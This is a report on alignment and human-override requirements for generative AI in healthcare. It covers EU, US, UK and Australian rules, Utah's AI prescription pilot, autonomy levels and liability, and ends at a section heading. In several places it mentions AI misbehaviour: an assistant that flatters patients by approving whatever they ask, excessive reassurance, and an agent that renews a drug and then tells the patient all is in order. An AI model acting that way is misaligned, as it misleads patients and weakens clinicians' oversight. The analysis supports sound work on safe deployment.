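# Alignment and human override as assurance requirements for generative AI in healthcare

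## What the two requirements are and why they are proposed

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind. In healthcare it writes up visits, drafts replies to patients and summarises records, and in Utah it now prepares decisions on repeat prescriptions. Some researchers and regulators want developers and hospitals to demonstrate two things before they rely on such a system for patient care. One is alignment, meaning the system's behaviour follows the aims of good clinical care. The other is human override, meaning a person can stop, change or reverse what the system does. Both are assurance requirements, so a developer's belief that a system meets them counts for little without evidence that other people can check.

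### What generative AI does in healthcare

Physicians currently use AI mostly for reading and writing. In the American Medical Association's survey, the *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 39% of physicians in 2026 used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients' online messages. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Over 80% of physicians use some form of AI professionally, twice the 2023 share, according to the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*.

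Medical software used AI long before generative systems arrived. A model that predicts sepsis, for example, might take a fixed set of measurements and return a risk score, and the same measurements will produce the same score each time. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing that the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), prepared for its advisers, describes such models as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. Generative systems, by contrast, can give different answers to the same input. They also accept free text, so a user can enter a combination of symptoms, results and history that no developer tried. Some of their output is false but looks authentic, a failure known as hallucination.

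Generative AI products also change after a hospital has bought them. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, lists the parts whose updates can alter a product's behaviour: the underlying model, the prompts (standing instructions to the model), the way the product retrieves information, the guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, and the user interface. Many products run on another company's general-purpose model, and the seller may know little about how that company trained the model or when the model will change.

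This weakens the usual way of checking medical software, which is to test it thoroughly once and then trust it. A good result applies only to the version and inputs tested. Buyers also cannot rely on FDA authorisation, because although the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that none were generative.

### The terms

Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour follows stated aims and values, here those of good clinical care. Measuring it requires writing those aims down first. Alignment is also different from medical knowledge, since a prescribing assistant could recall every dosing guideline correctly and still tend to approve whatever the patient asks for, because human raters gave agreeable answers higher marks during training.

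Human override is a person's power and practical means to reject, change, stop or reverse a system's output or action. A nurse who has the authority to cancel an order but no way to do so on the screen lacks the means. Override is one part of human oversight, which is the wider activity of watching a system and intervening. A clinic can have extensive oversight but little override if, for example, it relies on a careful monthly audit that finds wrong prescriptions several weeks after patients began taking them.

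Assurance means using argument and evidence to give other people good reason to be confident in a system. Safety engineers often present these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### A desirable property and a structural requirement

Suppose a hospital wants people to check what its prescribing software produces. Its policy might read "clinicians should review outputs" or "no order leaves the system without a logged approval".

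The first sentence describes a desirable property. Staff probably do read the orders when they aren't busy, but the software works the same whether or not they do. If half of a day's orders go out unread, the hospital may never find out. The second sentence describes a structural requirement, which is a condition built into the system and its workflow. Nobody may deploy the system without it, however well the system performs. In this case, the software holds each order until a clinician approves it. An inspector can test that in an afternoon by trying to push an order through without approval and then checking the log against the pharmacy's records.

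The words "however well it performs" are the demanding part of that definition. A structural requirement can't be traded against other properties, so a hospital can't accept less review because the software is very accurate, as it could if review were only desirable. Software that is right 999 times in 1,000 still fails if an order can bypass the approval step.

Software engineers have been slow to specify human oversight this strictly. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) point out that their discipline has mature methods for specifying privacy, security and safety, but often acknowledges oversight as desirable without specifying it. They propose explicit requirements for where human judgment applies, how people review or override decisions, and who stays accountable. They assess current practice against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an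 international standard for requirements. It lists verifiability as one characteristic of a good requirement, and "Clinicians should review outputs" is hard to verify.

In January 2026, Utah announced the country's first state-approved program that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, made by the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). When the state's medical board called for an immediate suspension, the department replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews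 every refill. This review is a structural requirement, but it applies only during one stage of the program.

An approval step proves that somebody approved the order, but not that they read it. The makers of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, offer the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes from three scribes already in use and found verified failures at a rate of 24.8%, even after leaving out invented identities and dates, which a patient record would have supplied. Any safety in those notes therefore depends on how closely the signing clinician reads them, which the signature does not measure.

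Alignment is harder to make structural because it is a matter of degree, so it cannot itself serve as a pass-or-fail condition. A hospital can instead insist on an alignment protocol, a documented procedure for stating the system's values, training or configuring it to follow them, and checking that it does. For example, putting patients' long-term health first is a desirable property of an assistant. The hospital can write it down as a value and add a structural requirement that no version goes live until it has passed agreed tests against the written values, though the assurance this gives depends on the quality of the tests.

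### The two proposals of 2026

Two papers from the summer of 2026 state the requirements most directly. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, July 2026) proposes a new regulatory standard under which a developer would have to demonstrate that a product's values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe and beneficial outcomes. The standard would apply to the finished product in a defined use, not to the language model inside it. The paper is mainly about mental health chatbots, many of which work without a clinician to approve each reply.

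A month later Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argued that no diagnostic system acting on its own should produce an outcome that is "final and unreviewable". They write about sub-Saharan Africa, where some tuberculosis screening software reads chest X-rays because there is no radiologist to do it. They say earlier writers treated human oversight as a desirable property of good design, whereas they treat human override as a "non-negotiable structural requirement" that buyers should verify before signing a contract.

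Both papers start from a gap in accountability. A clinician who reviews and endorses an output answers for it, but without that clinician, Brown and Yamoah say, accountability becomes structurally unclear. They propose guaranteeing a route back to a human. Williams and colleagues look for grounds to trust the product's conduct when no human is checking it. They doubt that filtering single messages would be enough, because some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, build up over weeks of conversations that look harmless individually. The two remedies are compatible, since a product can handle most cases alone and still let any patient or clinician call for a human review before its output takes effect.

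Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet. Brown and Yamoah call their principles "theoretically grounded hypotheses" and leave the testing to others. Williams and colleagues illustrate their standard with a fictional therapy product and concede that the science of measuring alignment lacks the depth a regulator would expect from a field like pharmacology. They want regulators to adopt the standard anyway, to give developers a reason to build that science. This is a fair argument for setting a standard, but a weaker one for trusting the first developer who claims to meet it.

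*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey in which prescribers showed very low support for AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. This was true for every category of drug, even though 86% of the respondents already used AI in their work.

### A running example

A hypothetical clinic group shows how the two requirements fit together. Its figures are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

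The group receives 10,000 requests a month to renew prescriptions. A generative assistant reads each request alongside the patient's record and drafts a decision to renew, refuse, or refer to a clinician. Reviewers look at each draft before it takes effect. Each month, 100 of the drafts (1%) contain a clinically significant error, such as renewing a drug at the old dose when a recent blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. Reviewers catch 60 of these errors, and the other 40 reach patients.

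The share that reviewers detect and correct before an error affects a patient is the catch rate, here 60%. The general formula is:

**errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

With the clinic group's figures, that is 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 40.

Alignment work lowers the error rate by making the assistant produce fewer bad drafts. Override raises the catch rate by giving reviewers the power and the means to stop the bad drafts that remain. Because the terms multiply, different improvements can have the same effect.

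| Situation | Significant errors drafted per month | Caught | Reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Error rate halved to 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Catch rate raised to 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both changes | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| No reviewers at all | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Williams and colleagues worry about the situation in the bottom row, where there is no reviewer. The catch rate is then zero, so the rate of uncaught errors depends entirely on the error rate.

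The table assumes that the two rates move independently, but in practice they may not. Suppose an update to the assistant removes 50 of the 100 monthly errors, but those 50 are all blatant ones that reviewers would have caught anyway. Reviewers now catch 10 of the remaining 50, so the catch rate drops to 20%. Patients are no safer, because 40 errors still reach them each month, as many as before the update.

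Real data provide weak evidence of this pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated check of AI-drafted replies to 1,570 patient messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded, so clinicians seemed to avoid the worse ones. But a few subtle errors were more common in the drafts they used. For example, the rate of failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points higher. In 132 drafts, that is a difference of one or two messages, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

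The clinic group's error rate can also be less reliable than it looks, because somebody has to decide what counts as a significant error. Fox and colleagues kept the AI reviewer, the evidence and all the settings fixed and changed only the instruction for judging possible errors in the scribes' notes. The share of these that the reviewer upheld went from 9.3% to 79.0%. An error rate of 1% is therefore hard to interpret unless the clinic group also states who counted the errors and by what rule.

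Agreement between clinicians and software is no substitute for either rate. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Even with a larger sample and independent physicians, the remaining 9% would mix real errors with differences of opinion, and the 91% would include any errors the physicians also missed. To calculate a catch rate, the clinic group needs to know how many errors the recommendations contained.

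## What the rules require, and of whom

None of the laws below requires a developer to write down a product's values and show that the product follows them. Several require human oversight, but the most detailed of these, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The most thorough US document on generative AI is a discussion paper with no legal force. For now, a product mostly has to comply with older medical device and data protection laws, plus a few US state laws.

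| Rule | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14: design for human oversight | Companies that supply high-risk systems | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2): assign competent overseers | Organisations that use those systems | Same date |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22: limits on automated decisions | The organisation responsible for the decision | In force since 2018 |
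| US medical device law | Manufacturers | In force |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Nobody | Comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
| California and Illinois laws reserving decisions for licensed people | Health insurers in California, therapy services in Illinois | In force |
| Australian and UK medical device law | Manufacturers of software with a medical purpose | In force |

### The five abilities in Article 14

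The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties fall on systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI medical devices to meet this test. The main exceptions are low-risk products that manufacturers may certify themselves. The clinic group's renewal assistant would probably count as high-risk in the EU, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs outside assessment. A scribe that only transcribes a consultation may not be a medical device.

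Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the people assigned to oversight must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

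The people who oversee the system must understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. A reviewer at the clinic group might need to know, for instance, that the assistant tends to miss blood tests that arrive as scanned letters.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This duty is weak because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve the wrong dose at the end of a long shift. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also argue that the focus on providers neglects causes in the design and the setting of the work.

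The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. For a risk score, that means knowing what 0.7 stands for. Generated text is easier to read, but it is difficult to tell which of its sentences the patient's record supports.

The rules also require override in the strict sense, which means the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Rejecting a draft prescription renewal is simple, but reversing one that has been issued is harder because the patient may already have taken some of the tablets.

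Finally, someone must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is a fallback condition for the service, chosen so that stopping the system does not itself cause harm. If the clinic group switches off its assistant, 10,000 requests a month will still arrive, and some patients will run out of medicine unless staff can handle the requests.

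These rules give people the power to intervene but don't require anyone to approve each output. A hospital could let a system act alone and still comply if the oversight suited the risk. The same article does require approval when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act does not extend this requirement to medicine.

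Article 26(2) places the matching duty on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An administrator who cannot refuse a renewal lacks the authority. Support is harder to judge because the article sets no minimum time or staffing. At two minutes each, reviewing the clinic group's 10,000 monthly drafts takes about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time reviewers. If the group employs only one, it has arguably failed to support that person, even if they are well qualified.

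### What the EU postponed, and what already applies

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk systems that includes emergency patient triage.

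Industry associations wanted device law alone to set the AI requirements, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most duties do not apply directly. The final regulation moves machinery there but keeps medical devices under the high-risk rules.

Those rules could still be narrowed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act because product law already protects people equally well. It could therefore relax a provider's duty under Article 14 to design for oversight, but a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversight under Article 26, which is outside that range. The case for relaxing Article 14 looks debatable, because device law requires risk control and usable design but has no comparable list of oversight abilities. A separate Commission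 proposal from December 2025 goes further. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the primary framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a product model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Any significant design change triggers full compliance, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Generative products may benefit little because their makers often replace the underlying language model, but the Omnibus gives no test for whether such a replacement is significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

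Some parts of the Act already apply. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

Article 22 of the GDPR is older and gives rights to the patient instead of the reviewer. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and the conditions are tighter for health data. Where it relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The Omnibus leaves these rules in place.

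A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a clinician signs it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A patient could make a similar argument against a clinic whose reviewers approve nearly every refusal the software drafts.

The AI Act does not require alignment as such. The Omnibus lists the risks that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. A provider could satisfy these rules without writing down what its assistant should do when a patient's wishes conflict with their long-term health. Laux and Ruschemeier note more generally that the Act leaves important normative decisions to developers and users, such as how much unequal treatment by an AI system is acceptable. An assistant that gives in to insistent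 patients could still break the rules on accuracy or risk management, but only if the provider thought to test for it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Firm policy may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance followed only years later.

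The paper sorts a device's functions by how independently they act and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out four levels of independence, which the clinic group's software could fit as follows.

| Position | What the clinic group's software would do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the patient's recent kidney results |
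| Action-directing information | Tell the patient to stop taking a drug |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Draft a renewal and hold it for approval |
| Fully autonomous action | Send the renewal straight to the pharmacy |

Autonomy alone does not put a function in the highest risk group. The FDA rates prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when both are similarly supervised.

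The FDA would judge a function by what it does and give little weight to its label. Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The FDA may rate a function as riskier for patients than for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would look at whole conversations, since a chatbot can begin with general information and end by directing treatment. The agency would also count sending everybody to the emergency department as a failure.

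The first axis gives credit for supervision without measuring how well it works. The clinic group's assistant would be in the supervised column whether its reviewers caught 60% of the errors or 6%. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the FDA may evaluate the human and the AI as a team for some uses, which could help. A team test would count the 40 significant errors a month that get past the clinic group's reviewers, rather than all 100 that the assistant makes.

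For evidence before launch, the FDA borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors. The company would first run the finished product through benchmarks, which are standard tests that do not involve patient care. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use. Innolitics lists five ways to do this, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside real care but nobody acts on its output
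- sessions with actors playing patients
- clinicians' judgments of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. It also asks what a fair comparison would be when a question has no single correct answer. The device could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini adds a third option, which is what patients would have without the device. That might be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

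The benchmarks come closer to an alignment requirement than anything in the AI Act. Several of their ten elements concern conduct more than knowledge. Testers would check whether a product reassures patients too readily, keeps to its role under emotional manipulation, admits uncertainty and avoids coercive language. Automation bias is covered under communication, so the FDA would examine how the product contributes to it, whereas Article 14 relies on the reviewer being aware of it. Products that carry out several steps by themselves, known as agents, would be tested on an extra element, including whether they pause for a human before doing something irreversible.

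The paper gives no source for the pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that acceptance criteria should come from design requirements, and that the FDA does not discuss how a developer should write those requirements for a generative product. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing. Her objection is about device engineering in general, but it applies especially to alignment, because a tester cannot mark an assistant down for excessive reassurance until somebody has decided how much reassurance good care involves.

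The most contested proposal is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version at one moment, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz is more doubtful that the trade would work in practice. She writes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to use it, and that the controls after launch may need new legal authority.

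The value of the trade depends on whether monitoring can detect harm in time. Suppose a change of model raises the clinic group's error rate from 1% to 1.5%. Independent clinicians who review 200 drafts a month would expect to find two errors before the change and three after, even if they missed none. Chance alone often produces a difference of one, so they could not tell that the error rate had risen. Across all the group's drafts, errors would rise from 100 to 150 a month. With the catch rate still at 60%, the number reaching patients would rise from 40 to 60.

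### What binds products in the United States now

The discussion paper does not change which products count as medical devices. Congress has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights two of the considerations for whether software qualifies. The software should support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and the professional should be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals.

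Some products do not need FDA review, partly because a clinician could check their recommendations. Nobody has to show that clinicians do check them, or that they find the errors when they do. Generative software is harder to check because it can produce a fluent explanation that is not the real basis for its recommendation.

UpDoc may be an exception to MedTech Dive's report that the FDA has authorised no generative devices. Innolitics describes it as a product cleared in December 2025 with a narrow language model function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics says the conversation is generative but has a fixed protocol behind it, which may explain why the two counts differ.

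Some states have gone further than the FDA and reserved particular decisions for people. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when they review requests for care, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

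These requirements are structural, so a therapy chatbot that treated clients by itself would be unlawful in Illinois even if it had excellent evidence of alignment, of the kind Williams and colleagues want developers to produce. Utah has taken the opposite approach in its prescription pilot, which requires physicians to review every refill only during the first phase. An American developer may therefore have to build different override arrangements for different states.

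### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, decides whether software is a medical device by its purpose. Device law applies to a language model supplied for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and a company that builds a general-purpose model into such a product may become the legal manufacturer. A general-purpose model does not become a medical device just because a user asks it a health question. Under the same test, device law does not cover an AI scribe that only turns speech into notes, but it can cover one that suggests a diagnosis the clinician never mentioned.

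This approach gives developers some control over their own obligations, because those obligations depend heavily on the purpose the developer states. It also leaves a gap when doctors use an ordinary chatbot for clinical work for which its maker never advertised it. No manufacturer has promised that the chatbot suits the task, and the doctor has to judge its output without the evidence that would have been required under device law.

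The UK's regulations, which date from 2002, also start from a product's intended purpose. They place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and no outside body checks it. In September 2025 the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The health service in England separately requires a clinical safety case for health software.

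British data protection law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for health data. It treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". This helps anyone specifying an override, because approving every draft unread would be unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

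Neither country's device law makes alignment a separate requirement. A manufacturer has to show that its product is safe and performs as intended, so it addresses any values when it states the intended purpose and lists the risks.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose one of the clinic group's 40 uncaught errors harms a patient. The assistant missed a kidney test and drafted a renewal of a drug at the old dose. A reviewer approved the draft after 20 seconds, at the end of a list far too long for one person. The company that sells the assistant had built it on another firm's language model, which had changed the week before. Each party contributed to the harm and can blame another.

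The FDA would place responsibility first on the company that sells the finished product, which has to evaluate the device as patients and clinicians will use it. Because that company may know little about the model inside, the agency suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential details of its training, weaknesses and updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the seller would still have to prove its own product safe. Under this arrangement, the firm that knows most about the model has no duty to the regulator unless it volunteers, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Article 53 of the EU's AI Act compels more openness by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that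 build on them.

In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It therefore wanted developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. It wanted an organisation to be liable if it makes physicians use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk.

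Under that principle, the developer, the clinic group and the reviewer have separate duties. The developer can find out how often the assistant overlooks kidney tests and correct the problem. The clinic group decides how many drafts each reviewer gets and whether the relevant test appears on the same screen. The reviewer is responsible for using reasonable clinical judgment within those conditions. A reviewer who ignored a clear warning would have little defence, but one who had 20 seconds and could not see the test result had no real chance to catch the error.

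Hospitals can make a similar case against developers. They cannot inspect a vendor's model, and a small clinic has too few staff and patients to detect a modest fall in performance. But a developer does not set a clinic's staffing, and it may never learn that the clinic has switched off an alert or begun using the product for children. A rule that put all responsibility on developers would therefore weaken hospitals' incentive to provide good oversight.

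The FDA has asked in a paper how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. The paper as a whole drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, providers and medical technology firms among the commenters.

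In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules. The Chamber represents device makers, model developers and health systems, so its members have different interests in where liability falls. Relying on clinician oversight is reasonable if reviewers have the time and information to catch errors. If they don't, it mainly lets developers shift blame to clinicians.

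Compensation follows separate rules. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Contracts have to settle much of the rest. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate with their model supplier for the right to stay on a fixed version and for notice before the model changes. A hospital can ask its own vendor for the same terms. If the clinic group had done so, it would have known about the new model a week before the patient's renewal and could have tested the assistant on kidney cases first.

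## Deciding how much authority the system gets

Before writing either requirement, the clinic group has to decide what its renewal assistant may do on its own, including whether a person must approve each renewal. A reviewer can catch a bad draft, but without one, patients' safety depends almost entirely on how the assistant behaves. Alignment evidence that is good enough when a person reviews each renewal may therefore be far too weak when nobody does.

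Existing rules offer little guidance on how much authority to give a system. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) points out that current frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should increase as a system becomes more autonomous, or what level of review remains meaningful.

### Five levels of autonomy

In November 2026 the Journal of Medical Internet Research published a five-level scale that could fill part of this gap (Liu and Liu, *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*). The clinic group could apply the levels to its own service as follows.

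| Level | What the system may do | Example in the renewal service |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Show the patient's latest kidney results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend a course of action | Suggest a lower dose, which the clinician then orders |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that goes ahead once a person approves it | Fill in the renewal order and hold it for approval |
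| A3, bounded delegated action | Act alone within set limits | Renew drugs on an agreed list |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | Adjust a patient's blood pressure drugs over several months as readings come in |

One of the two most important boundaries is between A1 and A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. At A1 the clinician still has to write the order, and choosing the drug, dose and quantity is itself a check. At A2 the order already exists, so a clinician can release it without working through those choices. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

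The line between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the system carries out delegated actions, which no person approves case by case beforehand. The clinic group's medical director may have signed the list of drugs months ago, but nobody checks this patient's renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) also puts the critical transition at the point where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions.

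Utah may put a similar distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on November 24. "Assistive" systems, which include A0 to A2, take no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system can act before the provider's review if it follows an approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system makes diagnoses or treatment decisions that no clinician meaningfully reviews. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one covering Doctronic's pilot.

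The draft would also treat anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. A clinic that moved its assistant from A2 to A3 could therefore take on a new legal risk.

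### Classifying an action within its workflow

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and action within a particular workflow rather than to a product, because a product usually does several things. The clinic group's assistant might display kidney results at A0, prepare orders at A2 and send patients reminders about blood tests at A3. One level for the whole product would be too strict for the reminders or too lax for the orders.

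The workflow matters because the same software can operate at different levels in different clinics. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) mentions inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. A hospital IT employee could cross the delegation boundary by changing a setting, without changing the model and perhaps without the vendor knowing.

An action's autonomy level does not measure how much harm the action could do. Renewing a hay fever tablet and renewing a blood thinner are both A3 if the assistant does them alone, but the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed before anybody notices. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) treats autonomy and consequence as separate axes, much as the FDA's discussion paper does. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) recommends setting separate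 thresholds for each task that define what an agent may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must escalate.

Assessing actions one at a time can also miss risks that arise from their sequence. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, argue that organisations now have to govern the pathway an agent takes as well as its answer, because an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that no blood test is due, renews the drug and then tells the patient that everything is in order. Permission to send messages seemed harmless by itself, but here the message reassures a patient who might otherwise have asked about the test.

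### The automation scope of practice

A scope of practice is the set of things a health professional is allowed to do. For example, a pharmacist may be allowed to renew some drugs but not to start others. Liu and Liu adapt the idea into an "automation scope of practice", a record of what a system may do and under what operating conditions.

Utah's draft would require something similar. According to Nonalgorithmic, a hospital would have to answer six questions in writing for every AI tool it runs. The clinic group's answers for a limited A3 permission might look like this.

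| Question | The clinic group's answer |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | The version tested in October, with the same prompts and settings |
| Which class is it? | A3 for renewals of listed drugs at an unchanged dose; A2 for all other renewals |
| Which patients is it used on? | Adults with a kidney test in the past year, excluding pregnant patients |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review it? | The pharmacy may dispense listed drugs; a clinician reviews everything else first |
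| Who is told when it fails? | The duty pharmacist, within the hour |
| Who answers for it legally? | The clinic group and the developer, under a written contract |

Each answer gives an inspector something to check and staff a way to know when the permission lapses. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. For instance, if the feed of laboratory results broke down, the assistant could no longer confirm that a patient had a recent kidney test, so the listed drugs would drop back to A2. The clinic group would then need reviewers for those drugs at short notice.

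### The renewal assistant at three levels

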